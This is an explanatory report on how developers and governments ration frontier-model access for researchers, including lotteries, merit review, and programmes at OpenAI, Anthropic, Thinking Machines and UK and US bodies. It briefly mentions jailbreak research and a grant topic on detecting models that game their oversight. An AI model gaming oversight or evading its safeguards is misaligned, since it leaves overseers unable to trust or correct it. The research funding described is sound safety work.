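# Lotteries versus merit review for allocating scarce frontier model access to researchers

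## What is being rationed and by which rules

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers mostly keep them on their own servers and charge for use, so outside researchers need a budget, free access or a special arrangement with the developer. Developers and governments give some access away, but more researchers ask for it than they can serve, so someone has to choose who gets it. Research funders have faced much the same choice for decades. Most ask experts to rank applications and accept them from the top down, but a few now allocate part of their money by lottery.

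In August 2026, OpenAI received more requests for free access to its models than it had seats. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications. Each chosen researcher could bring in four collaborators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), so the applications represented up to 65,000 seats. The first round had 10,000 seats, which OpenAI allocated by lottery among eligible applicants.

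Suppose a developer has 100 places and 700 researchers apply. The developer could read the applications and choose the best 100, draw names at random, accept the first 100 to apply, or give everyone a seventh of a place. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on what a "place" is.

### What researchers receive

The general arrangement is called structured access. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes it as letting people use and study a system within a structure that prevents leaks and misuse, while the developer keeps the model itself. The simplest form of access is a free seat, which is an account on a chat product. According to R&D World, OpenAI offers free seats, a version of ChatGPT for whole universities, and API credits. These credits are prepaid use of a model through its programming interface, which lets a researcher's own software send it thousands of prompts.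 Governments and universities also give out computing time, which researchers use to run models they have downloaded or trained themselves.

Other forms of access open up more of the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort them into five groups:

- **Sampling** is sending prompts and collecting outputs automatically. Fuller versions also show the probability that the model gave to each possible next fragment of text, and let the researcher change how it picks among them.
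- **Fine-tuning** is further training of the finished model, on the researcher's own examples or with a reward signal.
- **Inspecting** means looking at the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) or its gradients (the changes that a further step of training would make).
- **Modifying** means altering those values while the model runs, for instance setting one component to zero to see which behaviour disappears.
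- **Meta** covers what surrounds the model: training data, snapshots from earlier in training, families of related models in several sizes, and plain facts about how the developer built it.

An ordinary chat account does not meet even the lowest level of access in this taxonomy, because sampling, as defined here, must run automatically. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, call such taxonomies provisional, partly because new models may allow new kinds of access. They also warn that the categories are not fully separate, since a user with access to one component can sometimes extract information about another.

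Time is another dimension of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats it separately from depth, which it divides into black-box (prompts and outputs only), grey-box (some internals, and fine-tuning) and white-box (full access to internals). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Early access to an unreleased model is valuable because a bad result can still change the decision to release it, but it tends to be short. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

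### How limited access shapes research

Bucknall and Trager also recorded how researchers had accessed the models they studied in 66 AI safety papers published since 2020. They drew the papers from the output of five AI companies and from work that cited it. In 32 papers, the researchers or their employer had built the model. Another 22 used open-source models, 6 used an API and 6 combined routes. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 relied on internal access, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. None of the 44 papers on alignment (making models behave as their users intend) or interpretability (explaining their inner workings) relied on an API alone.

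The sample starts from companies' own publications, so it probably overstates how much of the field works from inside those companies. A count of finished papers also misses projects that never began, for which Bucknall and Trager's interviews with 12 researchers are better evidence. Seven of the 12, all with academic posts, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, which requires permission to fine-tune, and the largest open models were too costly and complicated to use instead. Another was interested in how models keep track of variables, such as when a user tells a model what x and y stand for. GPT-4 did this easily, but the researcher couldn't inspect its internals. The open models did it poorly, which made the researcher doubt that their mechanisms were worth studying.

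Eight interviewees complained of missing information about the models, which can lead researchers to wrong conclusions or keep them from reaching any. One published analysis attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method. Its author later learned that the developer had not used that method on the model.

Researchers who test model behaviour said that prompts and outputs were enough for much of their work, although a doctoral student added that without credits the experiments "can get pretty expensive", especially when the results have to be statistically significant. Interpretability researchers needed the deepest access, but most were still working on toy models, so the lack of access to large ones was not yet holding them back.

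Twelve interviews is a small sample, and the complaints about particular models date from 2023. But researchers probably still choose questions that they can answer with the access they have, so a rule for allocating access partly shapes what a field studies. Even a fair lottery for chat access does little for someone who needs to see a model's activations.

### Why places are scarce, and which of them divide

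The most visible cause of scarcity is computation, because every answer takes time on expensive chips, which the developer pays for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, links the free seats to OpenAI's disclosure, in the same week, of how it had cut the running costs of its agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks) and so could afford such gifts.

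Staff time is also scarce, because outside access beyond the ordinary product needs contracts, special accounts and records of who did what. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may have few people experienced with such safeguards, and that those people may have no time to spare. Longer evaluations also need employees to oversee them, and can conflict with release dates.

Access also creates security risks. A user who sees the probabilities behind a model's outputs can work out parts of its architecture, and one who can fine-tune the model or probe its safety filters may learn how to bypass them. A rival can use even ordinary outputs to train a cheaper model that imitates the original. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak information, and they expect precautions used in other industries, such as expiring accounts and document rooms on the company's premises,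 to contain most of the danger. They argue largely by analogy, so it is still unclear how often evaluators of AI models would leak information.

These causes matter to the choice of rule because they determine whether a developer can divide what it has. Credits can be divided to the cent, and for at least some experiments their usefulness shrinks more slowly than their amount. If a model passes about half the items on a test, the standard error of that estimate is 2.5 percentage points with 400 prompts and 5 points with a quarter of the credits, and so 100 prompts. The smaller share is enough for a researcher looking for a large effect, but not for one looking for a difference of three points. Seats can't be divided as finely, but a developer can change how many people each grant covers. Each grant in OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, from November 2026, covers two collaborators,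 down from four in the July offer.

A place that depends on staff support is harder to divide. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A developer that split one 20-day slot into four five-day slots would get four shallow evaluations and have to negotiate four contracts. Where security is the constraint, wider access increases the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each recipient independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be just under 10 per cent with ten recipients and almost 40 per cent with fifty. Such a developer has a reason to limit the number of recipients even when it has spare computation.

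The choice between lotteries and merit review matters most when places are indivisible. Credits can be divided, so the developer should first ask whether it needs to select anyone at all.

### The rules

*Merit review* is the usual method. Experts score the 700 applications, and the developer accepts the 100 with the highest scores. If applications tie at the cut-off, the reviewers discuss them again.

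A *full lottery* involves no expert review. Everyone eligible enters the draw and has a one-in-seven chance of winning. In *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024) trace the idea to a 1998 proposal to abolish expensive review panels. They knew of no research funder that had adopted it.

The lotteries funders have adopted are partial ones, which keep the reviewers but limit what they decide. In a *threshold lottery*, the reviewers judge only whether each application is good enough, and a draw selects from those that pass. If 420 of the 700 pass, each has a slightly less than one in four chance of being selected. That pass rate is realistic. At the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the United Kingdom, around 60 per cent of applications for small research grants pass the quality check and enter the draw.

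A *tie-break lottery* leaves much less to luck. Reviewers rank everything as before, and the draw covers only applications too close to the cut-off to tell apart. For example, 80 applicants might get in outright while 60 tie for the last 20 places, giving each of the 60 a one-in-three chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses this design. Some funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation, mix the two designs. Reviewers select a few favourites directly, and a draw among the other good applications decides the remaining awards. Feliciani and colleagues stress that such a scheme can be nearly all review or nearly all lottery, depending on how many awards the funder leaves to the draw.

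*First-come, first-served* means accepting eligible applicants in the order they apply until the places run out. OpenAI adopted this rule for the 50,000 grants it announced in November 2026. The rule needs neither reviewers nor a draw, but it favours people who hear about the offer early and can apply at once. OpenAI reduced this advantage slightly by promising to email qualified people on its waiting list before applications opened.

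Under *invitation*, the developer approaches researchers it already knows or trusts instead of holding an open call. Outsiders cannot count the people it passed over.

*Priority by need* gives access first to researchers who would otherwise go without. The need can be financial, as when a researcher's university has no licence and no budget for one, or it can come from a research question that can't be answered with any lesser form of access. Someone has to check either kind of claim.

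Last, the developer can give *a small equal share to everyone eligible*, which in the example is a seventh of the credits each. Nobody is left out if a seventh is enough for useful work.

Any of these rules can follow a security check on the applicants, which is a separate matter from the merit of their science.

### Standards for comparing them

The obvious goal of an allocation rule is research value, which should be measured by the research that would not have happened without the access. A strong laboratory that would have bought subscriptions anyway adds little by winning free ones, so giving places to the best applicants may not produce the most additional research. Feliciani and colleagues use a narrower measure, "epistemic correctness", which is how closely the awards match the ranking that the same panel would produce with unlimited time and knowledge. This measure does not require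 knowing the true quality of a proposal, but a panel could score perfectly on it and still choose work that produces nothing useful.

The *burden* of allocating access includes the time applicants spend writing, reviewers spend reading, and the developer spends on administration. It should be proportionate to the value of the access. Three hours of a professor's time may be justified for a place with access to a model's internals, but they are hard to justify for a chat subscription.

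Feliciani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fairness. Unbiased fairness requires that irrelevant traits such as gender not affect the outcome, and distributive fairness requires that resources be spread evenly across eligible people. A lottery is unbiased from the first round, but it spreads resources evenly only over many rounds, because six in seven applicants in the example get nothing in any single round.

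*Independence from the developer* matters when researchers study the developer's own product, because the company has an interest in who examines it. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board separate from the firm's research could decide case by case, and Shevlane raises the option of handing some decisions about a model's use to a neutral third party. *Security* partly conflicts with independence. Kembery and colleagues write that a model that spreads too freely may be impossible to recall, while tight restrictions can delay safety research during the period when models are still fairly harmless.

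The remaining standard is how much the allocation reveals about the effects of access. A lottery produces winners and losers who are alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence of what the access did. Merit review selects people whom the reviewers already expected to do better, so a later difference may not be due to the access. *The experimental research funder's handbook*, from the Research on Research Institute, suggests a way to learn from a more limited use of chance, which is to run two selection methods side by side, accept what both favour, reject what both disfavour, and randomise where they disagree. Stafford et al. (2023) caution that such trials are often harder than they look, because many outcomes need a large sample to show a difference. Allocating ten thousand chat seats might provide a large enough sample if the developer follows up the losers as well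 as the winners, but allocating a dozen places with access to a model's internals almost certainly would not.

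## How laboratories and governments allocate access now

OpenAI runs a lottery for chat seats, while the other main programmes that give researchers credits, computing time or money choose by review. Their published rules are fairly clear about who may apply and when, but much vaguer about how reviewers choose between promising applications.

### Credits from developers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which is separate from its offer of free seats, gives up to $1,000 in API credits for research on responsible deployment, risk reduction and AI's effects on society. The credits expire after a year and work with any of the company's public models. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, in a country where OpenAI offers its API. Reviewers check whether the proposal is relevant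 and fits the programme's priorities, and whether the applicant and institution are genuine.

These checks screen proposals but don't rank the ones that pass. If more pass than the budget covers, OpenAI must use some further rule to choose among them, and the FAQ does not give one. Need may play a part, since OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers to apply and is "especially interested" in people with little money or institutional support, but applicants can't tell how much weight this carries.

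Researchers also can't be sure which topics still qualify. OpenAI's grants portal lists interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and robustness among its interests, but OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* leaves both out and adds others, such as economic effects and how people interact with AI systems.

OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and credits arrive roughly four to six weeks later. A researcher who applies in early April might start work in August. Anyone with $1,000 to spend can buy the same credits and start at once, so only those who need the grant have to wait.

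Anthropic offers a grant of the same size on a faster schedule. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company evaluates applications on the first Monday of each month and gives successful applicants $1,000, or more in rare cases. It supports only AI safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority. Anthropic receives thousands of applications each month, and sometimes thousands in one week, so it replies only to the people it accepts.

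Anthropic promises to review every entry carefully. Reading 2,000 applications at five minutes each would take one person about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. The company may have enough staff for that, and many applications are probably easy to reject. But at that volume, it is hard to believe that anyone compares the borderline cases with much care.

The award pays for ordinary use, but not for fine-tuning or access to unreleased models. Recipients must follow the same usage policy as everyone else, and experiments on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) can look like abuse and trigger enforcement. Researchers can win the credits through an open application, but an exemption from the policy requires already working closely with an Anthropic employee, who must ask for internal approval. Anthropic directs other researchers to its bug bounty, which rewards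 research on jailbreaks.

Anthropic limits access to unreleased models to a very small number of testing partners. OpenAI has taken applications for this kind of access at least once. In *Early access for safety testing*, it invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to examine its next frontier models.

A second Anthropic programme, AI for Science, comes closest to pure merit review. Under its official rules, last updated in February 2026, the highest-scoring eligible applications receive API credits each month. Applications are also assessed for biosecurity, to identify projects that could speed up harmful uses of biology. According to Anthropic's *AI for Science program*, the reviewers, who include subject experts, consider the applicant's contributions to science, the project's potential impact, and how much AI could accelerate it. Anthropic describes the evaluation as objective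 in the rules but keeps "sole discretion" over the choice of winners.

Winners must let Anthropic train models on everything they send and receive while using these credits, and they must take part in surveys and interviews. A team with unpublished results or confidential data might reasonably decide not to apply, however good its science.

*Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Unlike Anthropic's $1,000 awards, these grants support fine-tuning. Suggested projects include safeguards that survive further training and ways to detect when a model is gaming its oversight.

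Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* requires a short application for the size of the grant: a one-page summary, the researchers' CVs and some administrative details. The deadline was 25 September 2026, a month after the announcement, and the company promised to review proposals within a week. It judges proposals on their relevance to model safety, their feasibility, and how simple and general the method is. For proposals to evaluate models, it also considers construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Winners get model access and support for up to six months.

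Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) is stricter than the application form. It excludes government employees, except those at accredited academic institutions, and lets the company reject any application for any reason. Universities can't take overhead costs from the grant. Winners must also get written approval before they publish work that uses the company's materials or refers to the company, so Thinking Machines can in effect block a paper about its own models.

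Thinking Machines Lab uses a simpler rule for teaching, offering $250 in *Tinker* credits per student for classes that use the service. This is close to an equal share for everyone eligible, and it works because students in a class need roughly the same amount.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, runs the best-documented competition, the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. Awards range from £50,000 to £1 million and can include computing credits and help from the institute's researchers.

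According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those, for an overall success rate of at most 7.5 per cent. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the first stage.

Selection at that stage was based on a short form. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget, along with up to five earlier research outputs. Reviewers assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team could deliver. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and decisions were due on 17 September. If the institute kept to that timetable,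 reviewers made most of the selection within a week, using about two pages per project.

Applicants who passed the first review each worked for three or four weeks with a research sponsor from the institute, who helped to improve the proposal. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the sponsors also review the initial applications but do not sit on the final panel, because they might favour projects they had helped to shape. The panel makes recommendations and a selection board decides. Decisions were scheduled for November, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline.

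Funders can also score applications by their own criteria. Anthropic was one of the original funders, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total. The institute has a safeguard against sponsors who favour their own projects, but it does not address the conflict of interest that arises when a developer helps choose research that might criticise its products. It is unclear how much the funders' scores changed the first-round results.

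A good programme may also end before unsuccessful applicants can try again. The UK AI Security Institute announced a second round for the summer, but *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though other academic grants may follow. According to the institute's *Grants*, an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asked for research that would not happen without the money. However, applicants have an obvious reason to claim that they need it.

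### Public computing

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a public programme that pools and allocates computing time, data, software and models from federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. When the programme launched in January 2024, TIME reported that Nvidia would contribute $30 million in cloud computing and software over two years, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly providing access to their models.

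The NAIRR Pilot (2025) requires a three-page proposal for a full request. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, the call is open to US-based researchers and educators at universities, nonprofits and public bodies, and to startups and small businesses with federal grants. Applicants must use an institutional email address. Under the program's schedule, requests received by the 15th get a decision by the end of the month, and successful projects run for a year. More recent NAIRR Pilot slides describe peer review as approximately monthly.

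The date of an application can matter as well as its quality. Argonne's call runs until the pilot ends or the programme has committed all its resources, so a strong proposal for a popular machine may come too late. Individual resources can also have their own eligibility rules, so a researcher may qualify for NAIRR but not for the machine best suited to the project.

In September 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the effort, announced plans to make it permanent. A new operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, will run the national portal and take over suitable parts of the pilot. NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024.

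The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) has several access routes for different users. One call offered university and public-sector research groups time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, for projects in priority areas such as biosciences, materials discovery and defence. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* required applicants to answer 17 questions and promised a rapid decision by an independent panel of AI researchers. Projects had to be highly ambitious or offer an opportunity impossible without the machine.

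Applicants also had to show that they had already used graphics chips for frontier AI research, and that a shortage of computing power, not expertise, was holding them back. These requirements are a sensible way to avoid wasting time on an expensive machine. But they partly work against groups that have never had access to enough chips, because those groups will find it hard to show experience with them.

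Other AIRR routes have narrower rules. The *AIRR Gateway route*, from the national research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), covers work from fundamental research to experimental development. Applicants may use generative AI to prepare their applications, but a link to an outside website makes an application ineligible. UKRI warns that it may reject applications to its AI Open Access route that do not follow the guidance. The UK government's *Cloud access call* serves small and medium-sized British businesses, and its assessors ignore outside links.

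The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy and run supercomputers together, also invites applications specifically for AI projects.

### Checks, reviews and shorter routes

Computing programmes have to check whether a project can run on the requested machine, which matters less for API credits. NAIRR, for example, has offered specialised chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq, and software written for Nvidia's chips may need changes before it runs on them. An engineer can judge from the code, its memory needs and the hours requested whether the plan is realistic. Scientific reviewers can then consider whether the results would be worth those hours.

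Credit and grant programmes have their own checks of this sort. The Alignment Project verifies each organisation's legal registration and finances, and rejects those that show a risk of fraud or financial instability. Anthropic assesses biosecurity in AI for Science, and OpenAI verifies applicants' identities. Most of these checks determine whether an application is acceptable, which a competent person can often judge without looking at the others. When too many applications are acceptable, scientific merit review has to compare them. A lottery could replace that comparison, but programmes would still need the checks.

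Some programmes shorten the review for small requests. NAIRR, for example, awards capped start-up allocations within two weeks, based on a brief project description. The cap limits what the programme can lose on a weak project, and a small allocation lets a team test whether its software works before asking for more. NAIRR also speeds up review of requests to expand existing projects, where reviewers have already seen the work and can ask about its results.

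Researchers with urgent requests mostly rely on less formal arrangements. Anthropic gives an email address for those who, for example, run out of credits just before a major conference, but it doesn't promise more credits or explain how it decides which emergencies deserve help. NAIRR's Deep Partnerships, in which companies collaborate closely on selected projects, have deadlines and review times that vary by company, so they aren't necessarily faster.

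The main programmes compare as follows.

| Programme | Award | Who can apply | How it chooses | Timing | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Researchers at research organisations and nonprofits | Relevance, fit and legitimacy | Quarterly review, then about 4–6 weeks for credits | None in the FAQ |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more | AI safety and alignment researchers | Company review | Monthly | Thousands of applications a month; no count of awards |
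| Anthropic AI for Science | API credits, with no fixed amount in the rules | Researchers at research institutions | Highest scores, with a biosecurity check | Monthly | None in the rules |
| Thinking Machines Lab safety grants | Up to $50,000 in training credits | Adults and organisations, with most government employees excluded | Review against published criteria | Review within a week of the deadline | None in the call |
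| UK AI Security Institute Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes with computing | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide | Two-stage expert review | 8–10 weeks planned | 800+ applications, 101 shortlisted, 60 funded |
| NSF NAIRR pilot | Computing, models, data and tools | US-based researchers and educators | Peer review, with a short route for small requests | About monthly, or two weeks for start-up requests | 800+ projects supported |
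| UK government Sovereign AI call | Time on Isambard-AI | UK university and public-sector research groups | Independent panel of AI researchers | "Rapidly" | None in the call |

### What the programmes disclose

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) called developers' decisions about access "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". They looked at companies' safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define a trusted party.

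Kembery and Reed wanted each company to publish a "Responsible Access Policy". The company would test what a model can do under each form of access, assess the risks posed by each group of users, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access. It would also publish a summary of the procedure and explain particular decisions. Their paper is mainly an argument from a few companies' documents, so it can't show how well staff made these decisions. It also covers which groups should get which kind of access, a broader question than how to choose among applicants for the same credits.

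Researchers applying for ordinary credits can now usually find out what to submit and when to expect an answer, so "ad hoc" has become too harsh a description. OpenAI publishes its review months and what its reviewers check, Anthropic has written rules for AI for Science, and Thinking Machines published criteria and a deadline before it took applications. Some of this predates Kembery and Reed's paper, since Anthropic revised its external researcher programme in July 2024, a few months earlier.

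Allocation is still "opaque" because the developers' rules do not provide for publishing scores, and Anthropic and Thinking Machines both reserve the right to reject an application for any reason. This is nearly the opposite of the advance commitments that Kembery and Reed wanted. The written rules are most detailed for the least important access, and Anthropic's guide for outside researchers contains no criteria for its exemption for close collaborators or its selection of partners to test unreleased models.

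Programmes tell rejected applicants little. Anthropic does not reply to them, while OpenAI sends an email after its review. The Alignment Project gives them no individual feedback, although shortlisted applicants receive advice while writing their full proposals. Without reasons, a researcher can't tell whether to improve the project, choose another topic or try again. The programmes' public rules describe reviewers by role or expertise without naming them. This protects reviewers from pressure but prevents outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest.

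Without rejection rates, applicants can't tell whether the total time they spend applying is worth more than the awards. Suppose an application for $1,000 in credits takes two hours of a researcher's time, worth $60 an hour. If fewer than about one in eight applicants win, the applicants together spend more than $1,000 worth of time for each award. OpenAI's FAQ gives neither the number of applications nor the number of awards, and Anthropic's guide gives only the number of applications. The Alignment Project's odds are worse, at about one in thirteen, but its awards average roughly £450,000.

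NSF also announced a total of 800 supported projects without giving the number of requests. Hart (2025) reviewed the pilot's progress in a talk, *NAIRR pilot statistics and opportunities*, so fuller figures may exist outside the announcement. A success rate would show only how hard it is to win. Testing whether reviewers choose better projects than chance would require the scores and the later work of rejected applicants. The Alignment Project publishes a full list of its winners, so an outsider could follow their work, but there is no similar list of rejected applicants for comparison.

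## What reviewing gains when scores are noisy

Even a poor ranking of applications can be better than none. A common argument for lotteries, that reviewers rank applications poorly, therefore depends on how much useful information noisy scores contain. Fang and Casadevall (2016) may be right that panels cannot accurately identify the most meritorious proposals, as they wrote in *Research Funding*, where they suggested a threshold lottery instead.

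### A model of noisy scores

Suppose 1,000 researchers apply for 150 places, a selection ratio of 15 per cent. Each application has a true quality that nobody can observe, and its score is that quality plus a random error. The reliability, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. Scores are perfect at r = 1 and pure noise at r = 0.

High-scoring applications tend to be both good and lucky, so their expected quality is closer to average than their scores are. If quality and error are both normally distributed, an application that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected quality √r × z standard deviations above average. At r = 0.2, for example, a score two standard deviations above average implies an expected quality only 0.89 standard deviations above average.

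A funder that accepts the top fraction p by score therefore gets projects whose expected quality, in standard deviations above average, is

√r × i(p), where i(p) = φ(c) / p.

Here c is the cut-off score and φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at c. For p = 0.15, the cut-off is 1.04 standard deviations above average and the curve's height there is 0.233, so i(p) is 0.233 / 0.15, or 1.55. At r = 0.2, the gain from merit review is 0.447 × 1.55, or about 0.70 standard deviations. The average winner is as good as an application at the 76th percentile.

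Now suppose reviewers pass 600 of the 1,000 applications and a draw picks 150 of those. The draw doesn't change the average quality of the group, so the gain comes from the pass mark alone. For p = 0.6, i(p) is 0.64, and the gain is 0.29. A full lottery gains nothing. The table also includes a tie-break lottery, in which the top 100 applications win outright and the next 100 enter a draw for the last 50 places.

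| Rule | Gain at r = 0.2 | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit review | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| Tie-break lottery | 0.68 | 1.07 | 1.52 |
| Threshold lottery, 60 per cent pass | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Full lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules rank in the same order in every column. Since √r multiplies every gain, this threshold lottery achieves 41 per cent of merit review's gain whether the reviewers are good or bad. Noise shrinks the absolute difference but never makes the lottery better at finding good projects. The tie-break lottery loses only about 2 per cent of the gain, because the applications in its draw are nearly alike.

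"Quality" in this model means what the scores measure on average, which may not be the value of the resulting research. To account for this, one can replace √r with the correlation between scores and research value. At a correlation of 0.1, merit review would gain only 0.16 standard deviations.

Rejected conference papers offer a rough test of whether scores remain informative among applications that a panel has turned down. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) studied which papers a large machine-learning conference should have added if it had had a few more places, using 10,625 papers it rejected between 2017 and 2024. Over the next two years, the papers with the highest average scores drew more citations than a random selection would have, at all four numbers of extra places tested. Citations are a crude measure of value, Wang could trace them for only about 70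 per cent of the papers, and a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan. Still, one would expect this result if scores are noisy but informative.

### If a few projects hold most of the value

The calculation so far treats each step up in quality as equally valuable, which may not be true of research. Suppose instead that value grows exponentially with quality, so steeply that the best tenth of applications hold about three-quarters of the total value.

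At r = 0.2, merit review would then capture about 44 per cent of the total value by accepting 15 per cent of the applications. The threshold lottery would capture 22 per cent and the full lottery 15 per cent. At r = 0.5, merit review would capture 65 per cent, but the threshold lottery would capture only 24 per cent. The threshold lottery can't average more than 25 per cent, however good the reviewers are, because the draw turns away three-quarters of the applications that pass.

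If a few projects matter far more than the rest, a generous pass mark loses a lot of research value. This assumes that reviewers can tell an exceptional project from a good one about as well as they can tell good from bad. If they can't, or if they mark down unusual ideas, much of merit review's advantage disappears.

### What the reviews cost

Suppose two reviewers each spend half an hour on every application, and their time is worth $75 an hour. Reviewing 1,000 applications takes 1,000 hours and costs $75,000, which is $500 for each of the 150 awards. That is half the value of a $1,000 credit grant, but 1 per cent of a $50,000 one.

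A developer that spent the same money on credits instead could give out 225 grants of $1,000 by lottery, rather than 150 by merit review. At r = 0.2, merit review produces more total value only if the standard deviation of project value is more than about 72 per cent of the average. At r = 0.5, the threshold is 45 per cent. The standard deviation is well above these thresholds if a few projects hold most of the value. In the example above, 225 random grants would capture 22.5 per cent of the total value, against 44 per cent for the 150 reviewed ones. But if most small credit projects are about equally useful, the lottery produces more total value.

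Half an hour is short for a review. In *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review*, a survey of 258 grant reviewers, only 15 per cent said the whole process, including meetings, took them three hours or less. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers for a German teaching fund spent an average of 1.89 hours on a proposal of up to 9,000 characters. Two reviews of that length would cost $1,890 per award in the example, nearly twice the value of the credits.

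A threshold lottery saves some of this money only if deciding whether an application is good enough takes less time than scoring it. Suppose one person can do that in ten minutes, at about $83 per award. If this quick check were as reliable as the full reviews, which is a generous assumption, the first 0.29 standard deviations of quality would cost $83 and the remaining 0.41 another $417. A developer giving out small grants might reasonably stop after the check.

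Shorter forms and smaller panels could also make merit review cheaper. In one trial described in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, they cut review costs by 33 to 78 per cent, and the decisions still matched those of the usual process close to three-quarters of the time.

For large grants, reviewing costs little compared with the money at stake. For *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed people involved in four British funding schemes, where applicants requested about £849,000 on average and 23 per cent succeeded. Reviewers' time cost £1,793 per application and panel members' time another £911. Together, these come to roughly £11,800 per award, or 1.4 per cent of the average request. Only 11 per cent of people responded to the survey, so the figures are approximate, but even a large error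 would leave the share small. Applicants bore 89 per cent of the total cost, and a funder can reduce that only by changing what it asks them to write or how many of them apply.

### Choosing whom to put in the draw

A tie-break lottery needs a rule for deciding which applications count as tied. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) develops one for Switzerland's main research funder. Its statistical model treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the assessor's usual strictness or generosity, and random error, and estimates each proposal's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate.

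They use these estimates to calculate each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is at least as good. For example, a proposal with three rivals whose probabilities of being at least as good are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 has an expected rank of 2.2. If the budget covers seven awards, the seventh-best expected rank becomes the provisional funding line. Each proposal also has an interval that contains its true rank with 50 per cent probability. A proposal wins if its interval is entirely on the better side of the line, loses if its interval is entirely on the worse side, and enters the draw if its interval crosses the line.

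Heyard and colleagues tried the method on five fellowship panels from February 2020. The medicine panel discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method accepted five, rejected five and left four in a draw for the last two places. The science and engineering panel also had four proposals in a draw for two places. The other three panels had a clear gap at the funding line and needed no draw. The fellowship panels discussed only middling proposals, and the reliability of their scores was between 0.31 and 0.50. In panels for a larger scheme, which scored the whole range, reliability was 0.82 to 0.85. Similar proposals are harder to tell apart, so scores can be reliable overall but a poor guide near the funding line.

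The size of the draw depends on the width of the interval. Heyard and colleagues describe the choice of a 50 per cent interval as political, because lotteries are controversial and they wanted to keep the draws small. A 90 per cent interval would send more proposals to the draw on the same evidence.

The method is useful even without a lottery. In a simulation with 50 proposals and ten assessors, adjusting for how strict or generous each assessor was reduced the average squared error in the ranking from 4.3, using simple averages, to 3.7. The adjustment would probably help most in a programme where each assessor reads a different batch of applications, because an applicant's result then depends partly on which assessors they get.

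### Why noise alone does not justify a draw

The Swiss method uses a full probability model to decide when to draw lots. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) proved in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a funder with such a model never needs to draw lots.

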